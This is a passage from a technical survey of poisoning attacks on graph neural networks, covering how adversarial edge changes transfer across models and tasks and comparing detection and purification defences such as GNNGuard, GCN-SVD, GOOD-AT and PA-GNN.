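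$$\Delta\lambda_y = \pm\left(2u_{yi}u_{yj} - \lambda_y\left(u_{yi}^2 + u_{yj}^2\right)\right),$$

with a plus sign for an insertion and a minus sign for a removal. On 20,000 candidate changes to Cora-ML, the resulting estimate of the loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the true value, compared with 0.11 for an estimate based on the gradient. The attacker then makes the highest-scoring changes all at once. Inserting edges at a rate of 6% on PolBlogs reduced classification performance by more than 23%.

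To test transfer, they removed the highest-scoring edges and trained several other methods on the remaining graph. Node2vec is a variant of DeepWalk with biased walks, spectral embedding uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, and label propagation spreads the known labels along the edges. The table gives the change in each method's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, in percent.

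| Method | Cora-ML, 250 edges removed (3.1%) | Cora-ML, 500 (6.3%) | CiteSeer, 250 (6.8%) | CiteSeer, 500 (13.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, factorised | −3.59 | −5.22 | −7.59 | −9.68 |
| DeepWalk, sampled walks | −3.97 | −4.71 | −5.73 | −11.47 |
| Node2vec | −2.04 | −3.48 | −6.45 | −10.24 |
| Spectral embedding | −2.11 | −4.57 | −3.58 | −4.57 |
| Label propagation | −5.78 | −8.95 | −4.99 | −6.27 |
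| GCN | −3.34 | −2.33 | −2.21 | −8.61 |

Every method lost performance in every setting. For the five methods other than the GCN, removing the most central edges instead never reduced performance by more than 3.2%. The evidence for the GCN is weaker. On Cora-ML, its performance drop shrank when the number of removed edges doubled, and removing 250 central edges reduced its performance by 6.33%, almost twice as much as the attack did. This experiment also didn't test inserted edges, which most defences look for. Nettack provides better evidence about those because it mostly inserts edges.

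Bojchevski and Günnemann found no simple way to recognise the edges their attack selected. The top 1,000 edges on Cora-ML joined nodes of low, medium and high degree, and had similar centrality to the other edges.

### From one task to another

A poisoned graph may serve several tasks, but attackers design many attacks on a second task specifically for that task, so these are not cases of transfer. *GraphAttacker* (2021), for example, presents one framework for attacking node classification, graph classification and link prediction, but the attacker trains it against a model of each chosen task. Bojchevski and Günnemann wrote a separate version of their attack for link prediction. They targeted 10% of the edges in Cora-ML and three times as many unconnected node pairs, and the attacker could change only other parts of the graph. Changing about 12.5% of the edges lowered the model's average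 precision on the targets by almost 10%.

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test. Its attack, CLGA, needs no labels because it targets contrastive learning, in which a model receives two randomly altered copies of the graph and learns embeddings that make each node similar to its counterpart in the other copy and different from all other nodes. The attacker trains such a model, computes the derivatives of its loss with respect to the edges of each copy, and adds the two derivatives for each edge. If a random alteration has removed an edge from only one copy, its two derivatives tend to have opposite signs and cancel, so the sum gives more weight to edges that matter in the original graph. The attacker adds up these sums over several pairs of copies, changes the edge with the highest score,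 and retrains the model.

Zhang and colleagues then used the same poisoned graphs for node classification and link prediction. The table shows accuracy for classification and AUC for link prediction, both in percent, on Cora at a rate of 10%. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a real edge above a false one. GCA is a contrastive model.

| Attack | Designed against | GCA, accuracy | GCA, AUC | DeepWalk, accuracy | DeepWalk, AUC | GCN, accuracy | GCN, AUC |
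|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | GCN, classification | 61.7 | 85.0 | 55.5 | 83.2 | 63.3 | 81.8 |
| CLGA | contrastive loss | 68.1 | 84.2 | 63.8 | 83.9 | 76.9 | 81.5 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | DeepWalk's loss | 76.7 | 91.0 | 62.8 | 88.1 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| DICE | none (fixed rule) | 72.4 | 85.9 | – | – | – | – |

Metattack selects edges to cause classification errors in a GCN, but those edges harmed link prediction about as much as CLGA's did. The harm also transferred when both the model and the task changed. The AUC for link prediction with DeepWalk embeddings fell from 87.8% to 83.2% as the attack rate rose from 1% to 10%. Metattack even reduced DeepWalk's classification accuracy more than the attack designed for DeepWalk did.

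Results for DICE, a simpler attack, weaken the case that Metattack is especially good at transferring to other tasks. On link prediction, DICE came within a point of Metattack on Cora and did more damage on PolBlogs, where Metattack's effect did not grow with the budget. Damaging link prediction may therefore take much less careful optimisation than damaging classification.

Link prediction is also vulnerable to attacks that target it directly. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the variational graph auto-encoder, which uses a GNN to compute a probability distribution over each node's embedding and predicts edges from pairs of embeddings. The attack resembles Metattack, but it sums the attack loss over all training steps before differentiating and makes all its changes after a single training run. With budgets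 between 1% and 5%, it made the model predict a chosen false link in 90–100% of attempts and miss a chosen real one in 40–50%. A version of Metattack succeeded in 60–70% and 35–45% of attempts, respectively, and random rewiring in 15–20% and 10–15%.

These rates come from only 20 attempts per setting. The algorithm also does not rule out changing the target pair itself, and an attacker who can insert the false link directly has a much easier task. The results are weak evidence of transfer between models, because the attacker's surrogate was another variational graph auto-encoder.

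In an example on Cora, this attack raised the clustering coefficient from 0.24 to 0.30 at a rate of 20%, whereas Metattack lowers it. A detector that treats edges between unrelated neighbourhoods as suspicious could therefore miss edges that increase clustering. The same example gives some evidence that the attack also affects community detection. An algorithm found almost the same communities as before at a rate of 5%, but mostly different ones at 10% and 20%.

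### Why the damage carries over

Nearly all GNNs combine information from neighbours, so they share the weakness that the attacker exploits. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), the attack takes effect when a model's owner removes the influence of some training data. Edges chosen with a two-layer GCN as surrogate did about as much damage to a GCN without nonlinear functions. They did even more to a GAT, whose accuracy on Cora fell almost to that of random guessing. DeepWalk does not average neighbours' features, but its random walks also follow false edges, so it places unrelated nodes close together in its embedding.

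*Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* turns this into a strategy for attackers who know neither the model nor the task nor the labels. Its attack, TANDIS, changes edges so that the set of nodes near the target overlaps as little as possible with the original set. If $N$ and $N'$ are the two sets, the distortion is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|N \cap N'|}{|N \cup N'|}.$$

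Counting only direct neighbours, a node with three neighbours that gains three false ones has a distortion of 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Distortion should harm many models and tasks because any model's embedding of a node reflects its neighbourhood, so changing the neighbourhood harms any task that uses the embedding. TANDIS was effective against several models and tasks, but only as an evasion attack.

To do this harm, the changes must distort neighbourhoods and also violate the models' assumptions, which for most of them means homophily. Distortion alone cannot explain the harm, because random changes also distort neighbourhoods but lower a GCN's accuracy on Cora by only one point at a rate of 5%. A false edge between classes causes errors in a GCN, which averages over it, in label propagation, which passes a label across it, and in a link predictor, which learns from it which nodes belong together.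 On heterophilous graphs, effective changes no longer all lower homophily. Zhu and colleagues showed that such a change can either raise or lower it, depending on the degrees of the two nodes it joins.

A shared weakness explains why transfer is possible, but not how strong it will be. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three quantities that affect this. Suppose the attacker shifts an input by a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss. If $g$ is the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the input, and $\phi$ is the angle between the two models' gradients, then the target's loss rises by approximately

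$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\phi.$$

The first quantity is the size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|$, which measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack. The second is the alignment between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. When the angle between them is 60 degrees, the transferred attack has half the effect of one computed on the target itself. The third is the variance of the surrogate's loss, which measures how much the loss surface changes when the surrogate trains on different data. A complex surrogate tends to have an irregular loss surface, so the attacker may find a local maximum that exists only in that model. Attacks computed on simpler surrogates therefore usually transfer better.

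Demontis and colleagues confirmed these relationships for evasion and poisoning, but they tested handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In a graph, an edge change is never small, so the linear approximation is less reliable. Nettack's success with a linear surrogate is at least consistent with their account. MiBTack's gain from higher confidence is also consistent with it, since Demontis and colleagues describe high-confidence attacks as more transferable.

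The closest equivalent for graphs concerns attacks on features, for which Mafi and colleagues derived a formula. It splits the best change into a factor that depends only on the nodes' degrees and a factor that depends on the surrogate's weights. The first factor is the same for every architecture, so transfer depends on whether the second is also similar. The second factor was similar on Cora-ML with continuous features, where the attack lowered other models' accuracy by 56 to 58 points, compared with 57 for the GCN it was computed on. On graphs with binary features, other models lost only 21–69% as much accuracy as the source model.

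### Features from language models

Most attackers in these experiments use simple node features, such as word counts, to choose adversarial edges. If a defender replaces those features with embeddings from a language model, the victim model changes considerably, because the new features better indicate each node's class.

Ma and colleagues tested a GCN on graphs in which Metattack had changed 20% of the edges. With simple features, its accuracy was 74.6% on Cora, 74.1% on PubMed and 51.0% on a network of computer science papers from 2023 or later. With the best language-model features, it was 80.6%, 84.9% and 71.3%. Part of this gap already existed on the clean graphs, so the relative loss of accuracy is a fairer measure of robustness. That loss was also smaller with the language-model features, falling from 7.9% to 4.5% on Cora, from 14.0% to 8.8% on PubMed and from 11.6% to 4.2% on the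 newer papers.

The improvement was not universal, since a GCN with LLaMA-2 embeddings lost 16.9% of its accuracy on PubMed, more than one with simple features. Under Nettack, with five changes to each target, a GCN on Cora lost 32.0% with simple features and still lost 20.6% with the most accurate alternative. Of the three GNN designs, GraphSAGE was the most robust, as the column network was under Nettack. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours. With features from one fine-tuned language model, it lost only 0.2% on PubMed under Metattack.

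Language models may have seen the older citation networks during training, along with information about the labels. Ma and colleagues tested whether this explained the results by including different amounts of test data when fine-tuning one of the models. Adding more test data raised accuracy but hardly changed the relative loss under attack, so leaked labels are unlikely to explain the added robustness.

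Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a less favourable result in *Can Large Language Models Improve the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, which also introduced the defence LLM4RGNN. They computed Metattack's edges with word-based features, then trained GNNs with six kinds of language-model support on the poisoned versions of Cora and PubMed. At a poisoning rate of 20%, these models lost 23.1% of their accuracy on average and 37.9% at worst, while an ordinary GCN lost 35.5% on average.

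Both papers find that language models help, but they report different amounts of remaining damage. The ordinary GCN lost far less accuracy in Ma and colleagues' experiments than in the other paper's, even though both used the same attack, nominal rate and two datasets. Their GCN also scored 74.6% on Cora, while *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* reports 48.7% for a GCN at this rate on the reduced Cora. Their version of Metattack was evidently weaker in practice, so their small losses probably overstate how much protection the features give.

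### Where transfer is weak

An attack designed for one kind of loss may barely affect a model trained with another. In the comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the attack designed for DeepWalk had little effect on the contrastive model, whose accuracy on CiteSeer was 64.4% at a rate of 1% and 66.1% at 10%. The projected gradient attack also had little effect, with accuracies of 61.0% and 60.6%. Contrastive training drops many edges at random, which may keep the embeddings from relying too much on any one edge. But it doesn't protect against every attack, since Metattack reduced the same model's accuracy from 59.2% to 29.5% over the same range of rates.

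Transfer also weakens when the victim has a defence that the surrogate lacks. MiBTack's edges, computed on ordinary GNNs, were much less effective against defended ones. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar result for an ensemble that divides the graph into random parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions. Edges chosen with Meta-PGD against a single GCN transferred poorly to this ensemble. The paper attributes this partly to the division, which spreads the false edges over many classifiers, and partly to the attacker's use of the wrong model. Nobody has yet established a way to attack such an ensemble directly, because the attacker would have to differentiate through the random division and the training of every classifier.

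## Detecting adversarial edges from the poisoned graph alone

Most defenders have a single graph and do not know whether anyone has altered it. Ai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the usual assumptions in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*: the defender sees the poisoned graph and its training labels, has no clean copy, and does not know how the attacker chose the changes. The defender can still look for edges that connect nodes with dissimilar features and fit poorly with the patterns that genuine edges repeat, since adversarial edges tend to share these traits. Some defences delete suspicious edges before training, which researchers call purification. Others keep the edges but reduce their weight inside the GNN.

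### Edges between dissimilar nodes

Wu and colleagues proposed the simplest filter in 2019, after an experiment on one node of Cora-ML. Nettack had added false edges to the node, and a GCN trained on the altered graph misclassified it with a confidence of 0.998. When Wu and colleagues let training adjust a separate weight for every edge, the GCN classified the node correctly with a confidence of 0.912. Training had given low weights to most of the edges whose two ends shared no features, all of which the attack had added.

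Learning a weight for every edge adds many parameters, so Wu and colleagues replaced it with a fixed rule. For two nodes with binary features, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{11} + M_{10} + M_{01}},$$

where $M_{11}$ counts the features that both nodes have, and $M_{10}$ and $M_{01}$ count those that only one of them has. Two documents that each contain 20 words from the vocabulary, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or 0.11. The defence deletes every edge with a similarity of zero and trains an ordinary GCN on the rest.

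With this filter, the GCN correctly classified 60% of Nettack's 40 targets on Cora-ML and 77.5% on CiteSeer, up from 2.5% on both. Results were similar against three other attacks. The filter barely changed accuracy on the clean graphs, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer, and it added less than eight seconds to training.

As *DefenseVGAE* (2020) points out, the rule needs node features, which some graphs lack. It also lets through any edge whose endpoints share at least one word. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, attackers who knew about the filter exploited this, and their edges lowered homophily as much as those chosen against an undefended GCN.

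GNNGuard, which Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, designed as an addition to any GNN, replaces the single yes-or-no decision with weights that it recalculates in every layer. It measures the similarity of two linked nodes by the cosine of the angle between their current representations, and turns the similarities around a node $u$ into shares:

$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}, \qquad \alpha_{uv} = \frac{n_u}{n_u+1}\cdot\frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w \in N(u)} s_{uw}}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{n_u+1}.$$

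Here $n_u$ is the number of neighbours with a nonzero similarity to $u$. Suppose a node has two genuine neighbours with similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 and a false one with a similarity of 0.1. The genuine neighbours receive shares of 0.375 and 0.3125, the node itself receives 0.25, and the false neighbour receives 0.0625 instead of the 0.25 it would have in a plain average. However, the neighbours' shares depend on how their similarities compare with one another, so if all three had a similarity of 0.1, each would receive 0.25, the same as in a plain average.

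GNNGuard therefore also cuts edges. The two ends of an edge usually give it different shares, because each end divides by its own total. A small trainable function combines the two shares into a score, and GNNGuard sets the weight to zero if the score is below a threshold. Cutting many edges at once can make training unstable, so each layer mixes its new weights with those of the layer before:

$$\omega_{uv}^{k} = \beta\,\omega_{uv}^{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{uv}^{k}.$$

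The hat marks the share after cutting, and $\beta$, the proportion that carries over from the previous layer, is learned in training. On a citation network of computer science papers attacked with Nettack, a GCN without a defence classified 23.5% of the targets correctly. GNNGuard raised this to 35.0% without cutting, 40.5% with cutting but no memory of the previous layer, and 42.5% with both.

Zhang and Zitnik compared GNNGuard with Jaccard filtering and with GCN-SVD, a defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix. Nettack changed as many edges at each target as the target had neighbours. The table gives the percentage of targets that a GCN classified correctly after the attack.

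| Graph | No defence | Jaccard filtering | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| CiteSeer | 17.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| Interacting proteins | 21.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

Zhang and Zitnik attacked only nodes that the GNN had classified correctly beforehand, so full recovery would mean 100% accuracy. They describe this result as a recovery to roughly the level of an unattacked GNN, which is too generous because they compare it with the GNN's 72.1% accuracy on all of CiteSeer. Under Metattack, GNNGuard helped most when the attack was strong. On Cora, it raised a GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% at an attack rate of 5%, and from 53.1% to 72.9% at 25%.

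A later benchmark largely confirms GNNGuard's advantage on homophilous graphs. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, tuned every model on clean data and averaged results over several random splits. When Nettack changed one edge per target before training, a GCN misclassified 33% of the targets on Cora, 36% on CiteSeer and 34% on PubMed. GNNGuard reduced these figures to 7%, 6% and 4%, and was the best defence overall on these three graphs.

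The benchmark did not test attacks tailored to each defence, and one of its results suggests that this omission matters. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack that picks nodes by their degree and features, without optimisation. In 18 of the 45 poisoning settings with defended models, it did more damage than any of the optimised attacks, probably because those attacks chose the kinds of edges that these defences recognise best.

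GNNGuard's assumption of similarity failed on Chameleon, a heterophilous network, where the defence deleted every edge. Its misclassification rate in the benchmark was therefore zero under all attacks, because changing edges cannot affect a model that ignores them all. Zhang and Zitnik had shown that a different measure of similarity can help on such graphs. On an artificial graph in which a node's label depends on its position in a repeated shape, they compared counts of small patterns around each node, such as triangles and stars. A GCN's accuracy on attacked nodes rose from 38.5% to 71.5%. But the defender must know in advance what kind of similarity genuine edges reflect.

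### Edges that do not fit the rest of the graph

GCN-SVD, proposed by Entezari and colleagues in 2020, uses only the edges. A singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each weighted by its singular value $\sigma_i$:

$$A = \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad A_r = \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Broad patterns, such as dense groups of nodes, have large singular values, while isolated irregularities contribute mostly to the small ones. According to *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, GCN-SVD is based on the observation that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values. It therefore keeps the $r$ strongest patterns and trains a GCN on the resulting matrix, $A_r$.

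Many genuine edges are irregular too. Even the clean reduced Cora has a high rank, so dropping the weak patterns also removes real information, and *DefenseVGAE* reports that GCN-SVD sometimes performs poorly on clean data. The method also needs a lot of memory because, as *GARNET* (2022) explains, the simplified matrix is dense, with some weight for nearly every pair of nodes. For OGB-arXiv, a citation network with 169,343 papers, the matrix would contain 28.7 billion numbers, or about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each. GCN-SVD ran out of memory on this network in tests reported in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025).

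Pro-GNN, by Jin and colleagues (2020), combines the structural clue with the similarity of features. It treats the graph itself as something to learn, and fits a new weighted adjacency matrix $S$ together with the classifier's weights $\theta$. In slightly simplified form, it minimises

$$\|A - S\|_F^2 + \alpha\|S\|_1 + \beta\|S\|_* + \lambda\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\,\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + \gamma\, L_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(S)\right).$$

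The first term keeps $S$ close to the given graph. The second is the sum of all edge weights, so it favours a graph with few edges. The third is the sum of the singular values, which favours a low rank, and the fourth penalises edges between nodes with different features $x_i$ and $x_j$. The last term is the ordinary training loss. Training alternates between improving $S$ and improving $\theta$. The labels therefore also influence which edges remain, because reducing the weight of an edge that contradicts the known labels lowers the training loss.

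This flexibility slows training. In Ai and colleagues' speed comparison on Cora, one training pass took more than eight times as long with Pro-GNN as with a GCN. *GARNET* reports that Pro-GNN, like GCN-SVD, also produces a dense matrix and does poorly on heterophilous graphs. The defender must also set the strength of each term without a clean graph to check the result against.

EDoG (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines several methods for finding irregular edges and scores how suspicious each edge is. One component is a link predictor, which treats an existing edge as suspicious if it gives that edge a low probability. Another learns to rebuild small pieces of the graph by adding their edges one at a time, and treats an edge as suspicious if it would rarely add it.

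Both components learn from the altered graph, so they may learn the false edges as well. To limit this, EDoG trains the second component on many small subgraphs, each made up of the nodes within two edges of a starting node. Xu, Yu and colleagues report that more than 90% of these subgraphs contained no adversarial edge, even when Metattack had added edges at a rate of 5%. That is surprisingly high, because if the false edges were spread evenly, a subgraph with only 14 edges would be free of them about half the time. One version of the second component also discards the half of the edges that the link predictor scores as most suspicious, and trains on the rest.

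EDoG's first two components work poorly when an attacker connects many false neighbours to one node, because the false edges make each other look normal. For example, one neighbour from another class stands out among three from the node's own class, but three such neighbours do not. The third component handles this case by using a GNN's predicted labels to describe how mixed the classes around each edge are, then flagging edges whose surroundings are unusual. EDoG averages all three scores for edges at well-connected nodes and only the first two elsewhere.

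Xu, Yu and colleagues measured EDoG's detection by AUC, the probability that an adversarial edge receives a more suspicious score than a genuine one. Across Cora, CiteSeer and a company's network of transaction rules, the average AUC was 0.86 when the attacker added a single edge, 0.76 for several edges at the target, and 0.73 for Metattack. Against Metattack, the AUC was 0.97 on the company's network, 0.69 on Cora and 0.52 on CiteSeer, where random guessing would give 0.5. A much simpler score, which counts the paths between two nodes and gives less weight to long ones, averaged 0.70 against Metattack. EDoG's extra complexity therefore added little against the attack that most concerns a defender of a whole graph.

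### When most removals are wrong

When few edges are adversarial, even an accurate detector can remove more genuine edges than adversarial ones. Suppose an attacker adds 500 edges to a graph with 10,000 genuine edges, and a detector flags 90% of the adversarial edges and 10% of the genuine ones. It would remove 450 adversarial edges and 1,000 genuine ones, so only 31% of the removed edges would be adversarial.

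The purified graph may still be better for training. Adversarial edges now make up 0.6% of it, compared with 4.8% before, and losing a genuine neighbour usually does less harm than gaining a false one. But the benefit depends on the strength of the attack. If the attacker had added only 100 edges, the same detector would remove 90 of them along with the 1,000 genuine edges, so only 8% of its removals would be right, and on a clean graph none would be. The defender does not know how many edges, if any, the attacker added, and so cannot tell how strict the detector should be.

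The detector in this example is also better than the ones above. If the scores of genuine and adversarial edges followed two bell curves of equal width, its error rates would correspond to an AUC of about 0.96. Under the same assumption, a detector with EDoG's average AUC of 0.73 against Metattack would have to flag about 66% of the genuine edges to catch 90% of the adversarial ones. The defender would lose about 6,600 genuine edges to remove 450 adversarial ones.

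EDoG's preliminary filter is an extreme case, since it would discard 5,250 edges from the same graph, of which at most 500 could be adversarial. This is tolerable because the filter only selects the detector's training data and does not decide which edges the classifier may use. GNNGuard's weights reduce the problem in another way, because a genuine edge with a low weight still contributes something.

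Ai and colleagues avoid judging individual edges. In one of their two training methods, the GNN learns from the node features alone before it learns from the edges. They argue that Metattack's edges do most harm in combination with the original features, so a model that has already converted the features into representations is less vulnerable. On Cora at a rate of 20%, this method raised a GCN's accuracy by 15% without slowing down training.

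### Detectors trained on the defender's own graph

The defences so far rely on general assumptions about what genuine edges look like. A defender can instead create examples of adversarial edges by attacking the graph they have, then train a detector to distinguish these from the edges that were already there.

Li, Chen and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with a detector called GOOD-AT. As Lee and Park describe it, the defender first trains a GCN and runs a projected gradient attack against it. The defender represents each edge using the features of its two nodes and the class scores that the GCN gives them, then trains a small neural network to separate the original edges, treated as normal examples, from those the attack inserted. The defender trains several of these detectors, each on different attack edges, and removes any edge in a new graph that at least one detector flags. Lee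 and Park used 20 detectors in their experiments.

Using several detectors makes an adversarial edge less likely to escape, but it also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 18%. Real detectors share many of their mistakes, so the true figure would be lower. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same detectors, but adds a trainable correction to the features of the nodes at both ends of each flagged edge instead of deleting the edge.

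Lee and Park's own defence, GPR-GAE, adds random edges to the graph instead of imitating an attacker. It adds one and a half times as many edges as the graph already has, then hides a fifth of all edges, gives random weights to the rest, and trains a purifier to restore the original graph. The purifier computes eight representations of each node, the first from the node's own features and the others from neighbourhoods of increasing size. Training determines how much each distance counts in each representation, and whether it counts positively or negatively. The purifier then uses the representations of two nodes to calculate a score between 0 and 1 for the edge between them. At test time, the scores replace the edge weights, and the purifier runs again on the result, up to five times. A separate GNN classifies the nodes using the final weights.

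The table shows accuracies, in percent, from Lee and Park's comparison on graphs attacked after training. The attacker computed the changes against an undefended GCN, with budgets of 25% and 50% of half the total degree of the attacked nodes.

| Defence | CiteSeer, clean | CiteSeer, 25% | CiteSeer, 50% | PubMed, clean | PubMed, 25% | PubMed, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 71.5 | 40.0 | 25.3 | 75.1 | 37.1 | 24.1 |
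| Jaccard filtering | 69.8 | 50.4 | 40.6 | 74.3 | 46.4 | 36.0 |
| GCN-SVD | 66.7 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 61.4 |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 | 60.8 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| GPR-GAE | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 73.5 | 72.0 |

The two trained detectors did better under attack than the two fixed rules, and GPR-GAE also barely reduced accuracy on clean graphs. Its purifier learned what genuine edges have in common by training on random edges, which do little damage themselves. This shows that the training examples need not come from a realistic attack.

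These results all depend on a clean training graph. Lee and Park studied evasion attacks, and they kept the validation and test nodes out of training so that the purifier could not memorise the graph it would later repair. A defender against poisoning has no such separation, and both methods would treat everything in the altered graph as genuine.

In the earlier example, the 10,500 edges used as genuine examples would include the 500 adversarial ones. Training would reward the detector for giving high scores to those 500, which are the edges it has to find, although it might still learn the right distinction from the other 95% of the examples. GOOD-AT describes edges partly by the class scores of a GCN, which would also have learned from the poisoned graph. Lee and Park did not test their purifier under poisoning, so it is unknown how much of its advantage would remain.

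### The missing labels

Training a supervised detector requires examples of both genuine and adversarial edges, labelled as such. A poisoned graph contains both kinds, but they are unlabelled. The defender can add new adversarial edges and label them correctly, but cannot certify that any existing edge is genuine. Node labels are of limited help because few nodes have them and many genuine edges also join nodes of different classes.

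In *Grimm*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to avoid needing examples of adversarial edges. Their defence records the path each node's representation takes during training. It generates a large range of possible paths, discards those that resemble the paths of nodes treated as reliable, and uses the rest to recognise abnormal paths. The defender still needs some nodes that can be trusted.

A defender could obtain labelled examples by inserting adversarial edges into clean graphs from a related domain, called auxiliary graphs. PA-GNN learns from such graphs how much weight to give each edge. Zhang and Zitnik object that this requires many clean graphs from the same domain, which GNNGuard does not need. Liu and colleagues argue that because attackers behave unpredictably, examples collected from one attack do not carry over to another.

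## How PA-GNN learns to discount adversarial edges from clean graphs

PA-GNN (penalised aggregation GNN) is a graph attention network with a changed training procedure. The defender first attacks trusted graphs to create labelled examples of adversarial edges. A penalty in the loss teaches the network to give adversarial edges less attention. Meta-learning then prepares the network to keep this ability when it trains on a poisoned graph, where the defender does not know which edges are adversarial.

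### The defender's graphs

Tang and colleagues assume that the defender has a poisoned target graph $G$ and $M$ auxiliary graphs $G_1, \dots, G_M$ that the defender believes to be clean. Some nodes in every graph have labels, and the aim is to predict the missing labels in $G$. Tang and colleagues' experiments used only two to four auxiliary graphs, although Zhang and Zitnik objected that PA-GNN needs many clean graphs. Training used labels for 40% of the nodes in each auxiliary graph and 10% of those in the target, with another 20% of the target's nodes reserved for choosing settings.

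A single set of weights, $\theta$, has to work on all the graphs. The first layer takes a fixed list of features and the last layer produces one output per class, so the graphs must have the same features and classes. The Yelp graphs do, since the classes are the same in every city and a place's features are always an average of numerical vectors for the words in its reviews. A defender could not use Cora as an auxiliary graph for PubMed without changing the design, because their features and classes differ.

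### The penalty on adversarial edges

PA-GNN computes attention in the same way as a GAT. At layer $l$, it uses a trainable vector $a^{(l)}$ and matrix $W^{(l)}$ to compute a score $e_{ij}^{(l)}$ for the edge from neighbour $j$ to node $i$. A softmax over the neighbours of $i$ then converts these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which repeat this calculation with their own $a^{(l)}$ and $W^{(l)}$. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a neighbour whose score is 1 lower than another's receives only 37% as much weight.

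To teach the network which edges deserve low scores, Tang and colleagues add a term to the loss. Let $E$ be the set of all edges in an attacked graph and $P$ the adversarial edges among them. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\min\left(\eta,\ \underset{E \setminus P}{\text{mean}}\ e_{ij}^{(l)} - \underset{P}{\text{mean}}\ e_{ij}^{(l)}\right),$$

where the means also run over the layers. The total loss is

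$$L = L_c + \lambda L_{\text{dist}},$$

where $L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled nodes. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\eta$ is the largest gap between the two means that still earns a reward. Tang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 100$ throughout.

A simpler penalty would minimise the sum of the adversarial edges' scores. Tang and colleagues report that this makes the scores unstable and prevents training from settling. This may happen because the softmax produces the same shares when the same number is subtracted from every score around a node, so the network could reduce the sum indefinitely without lowering any adversarial edge's share. Measuring adversarial scores against genuine ones prevents this.

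Without the cap $\eta$, the network could keep reducing the loss by increasing its weights, regardless of the effect on classification. For example, doubling the vector $a^{(l)}$ doubles every score in that layer, and so doubles the gap between the two means. Once the gap reaches $\eta$, the penalty is constant and only the classification loss still affects training.

### Learning a good starting point

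Tang and colleagues trained PA-GNN with model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) proposed in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* for learning new tasks from little data. A more obvious approach is to train on attacked versions of the auxiliary graphs with the full loss, then continue training on the target graph with its few labels, which is called fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues expected this to transfer poorly because the graphs differ in their data, and in their tests it lost accuracy faster than PA-GNN as the attack grew stronger.

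MAML looks for starting weights from which a few ordinary training steps produce a good model for any of several related tasks. If task $i$ has the loss $L_i$ and training takes one step of size $\gamma$, the adapted weights are

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \gamma\,\nabla L_i(\theta).$$

MAML then chooses the starting weights $\theta$ to minimise the total loss after adaptation, using steps of size $\beta$:

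$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i(\theta_i'), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i(\theta_i').$$

Joint training minimises the sum of $L_i(\theta)$ instead, which can lead to a very different starting point. Take a model with a single weight and two tasks with the losses $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ and $\frac{9}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$. Joint training settles at $\theta = 0.9$, close to the ideal value for the second task, because the same error adds nine times as much loss on that task. But the second task is quick to learn. One gradient step of size 0.1 removes 90% of the distance to its ideal value, compared with 10% for the first task. MAML minimises the combined loss after one such step on each task, so it starts at $\theta = 0.1$. That loss is 0.04 from MAML's starting point and 0.33 from joint training's.

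Finn and colleagues showed the same effect in a neural network that had to learn sine waves of different heights and horizontal shifts. After joint training, the network could not fit a new wave from five points, because the earlier waves had often required different outputs for the same input. With MAML, it could, and it was also accurate in regions where it had seen no points. In classifying photographs from five new classes with one example of each, MAML was 48.7% accurate, while fine-tuning an ordinary trained network was 28.9% accurate.

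The update needs a gradient through a gradient, because $\theta_i'$ depends on $\theta$ in two ways:

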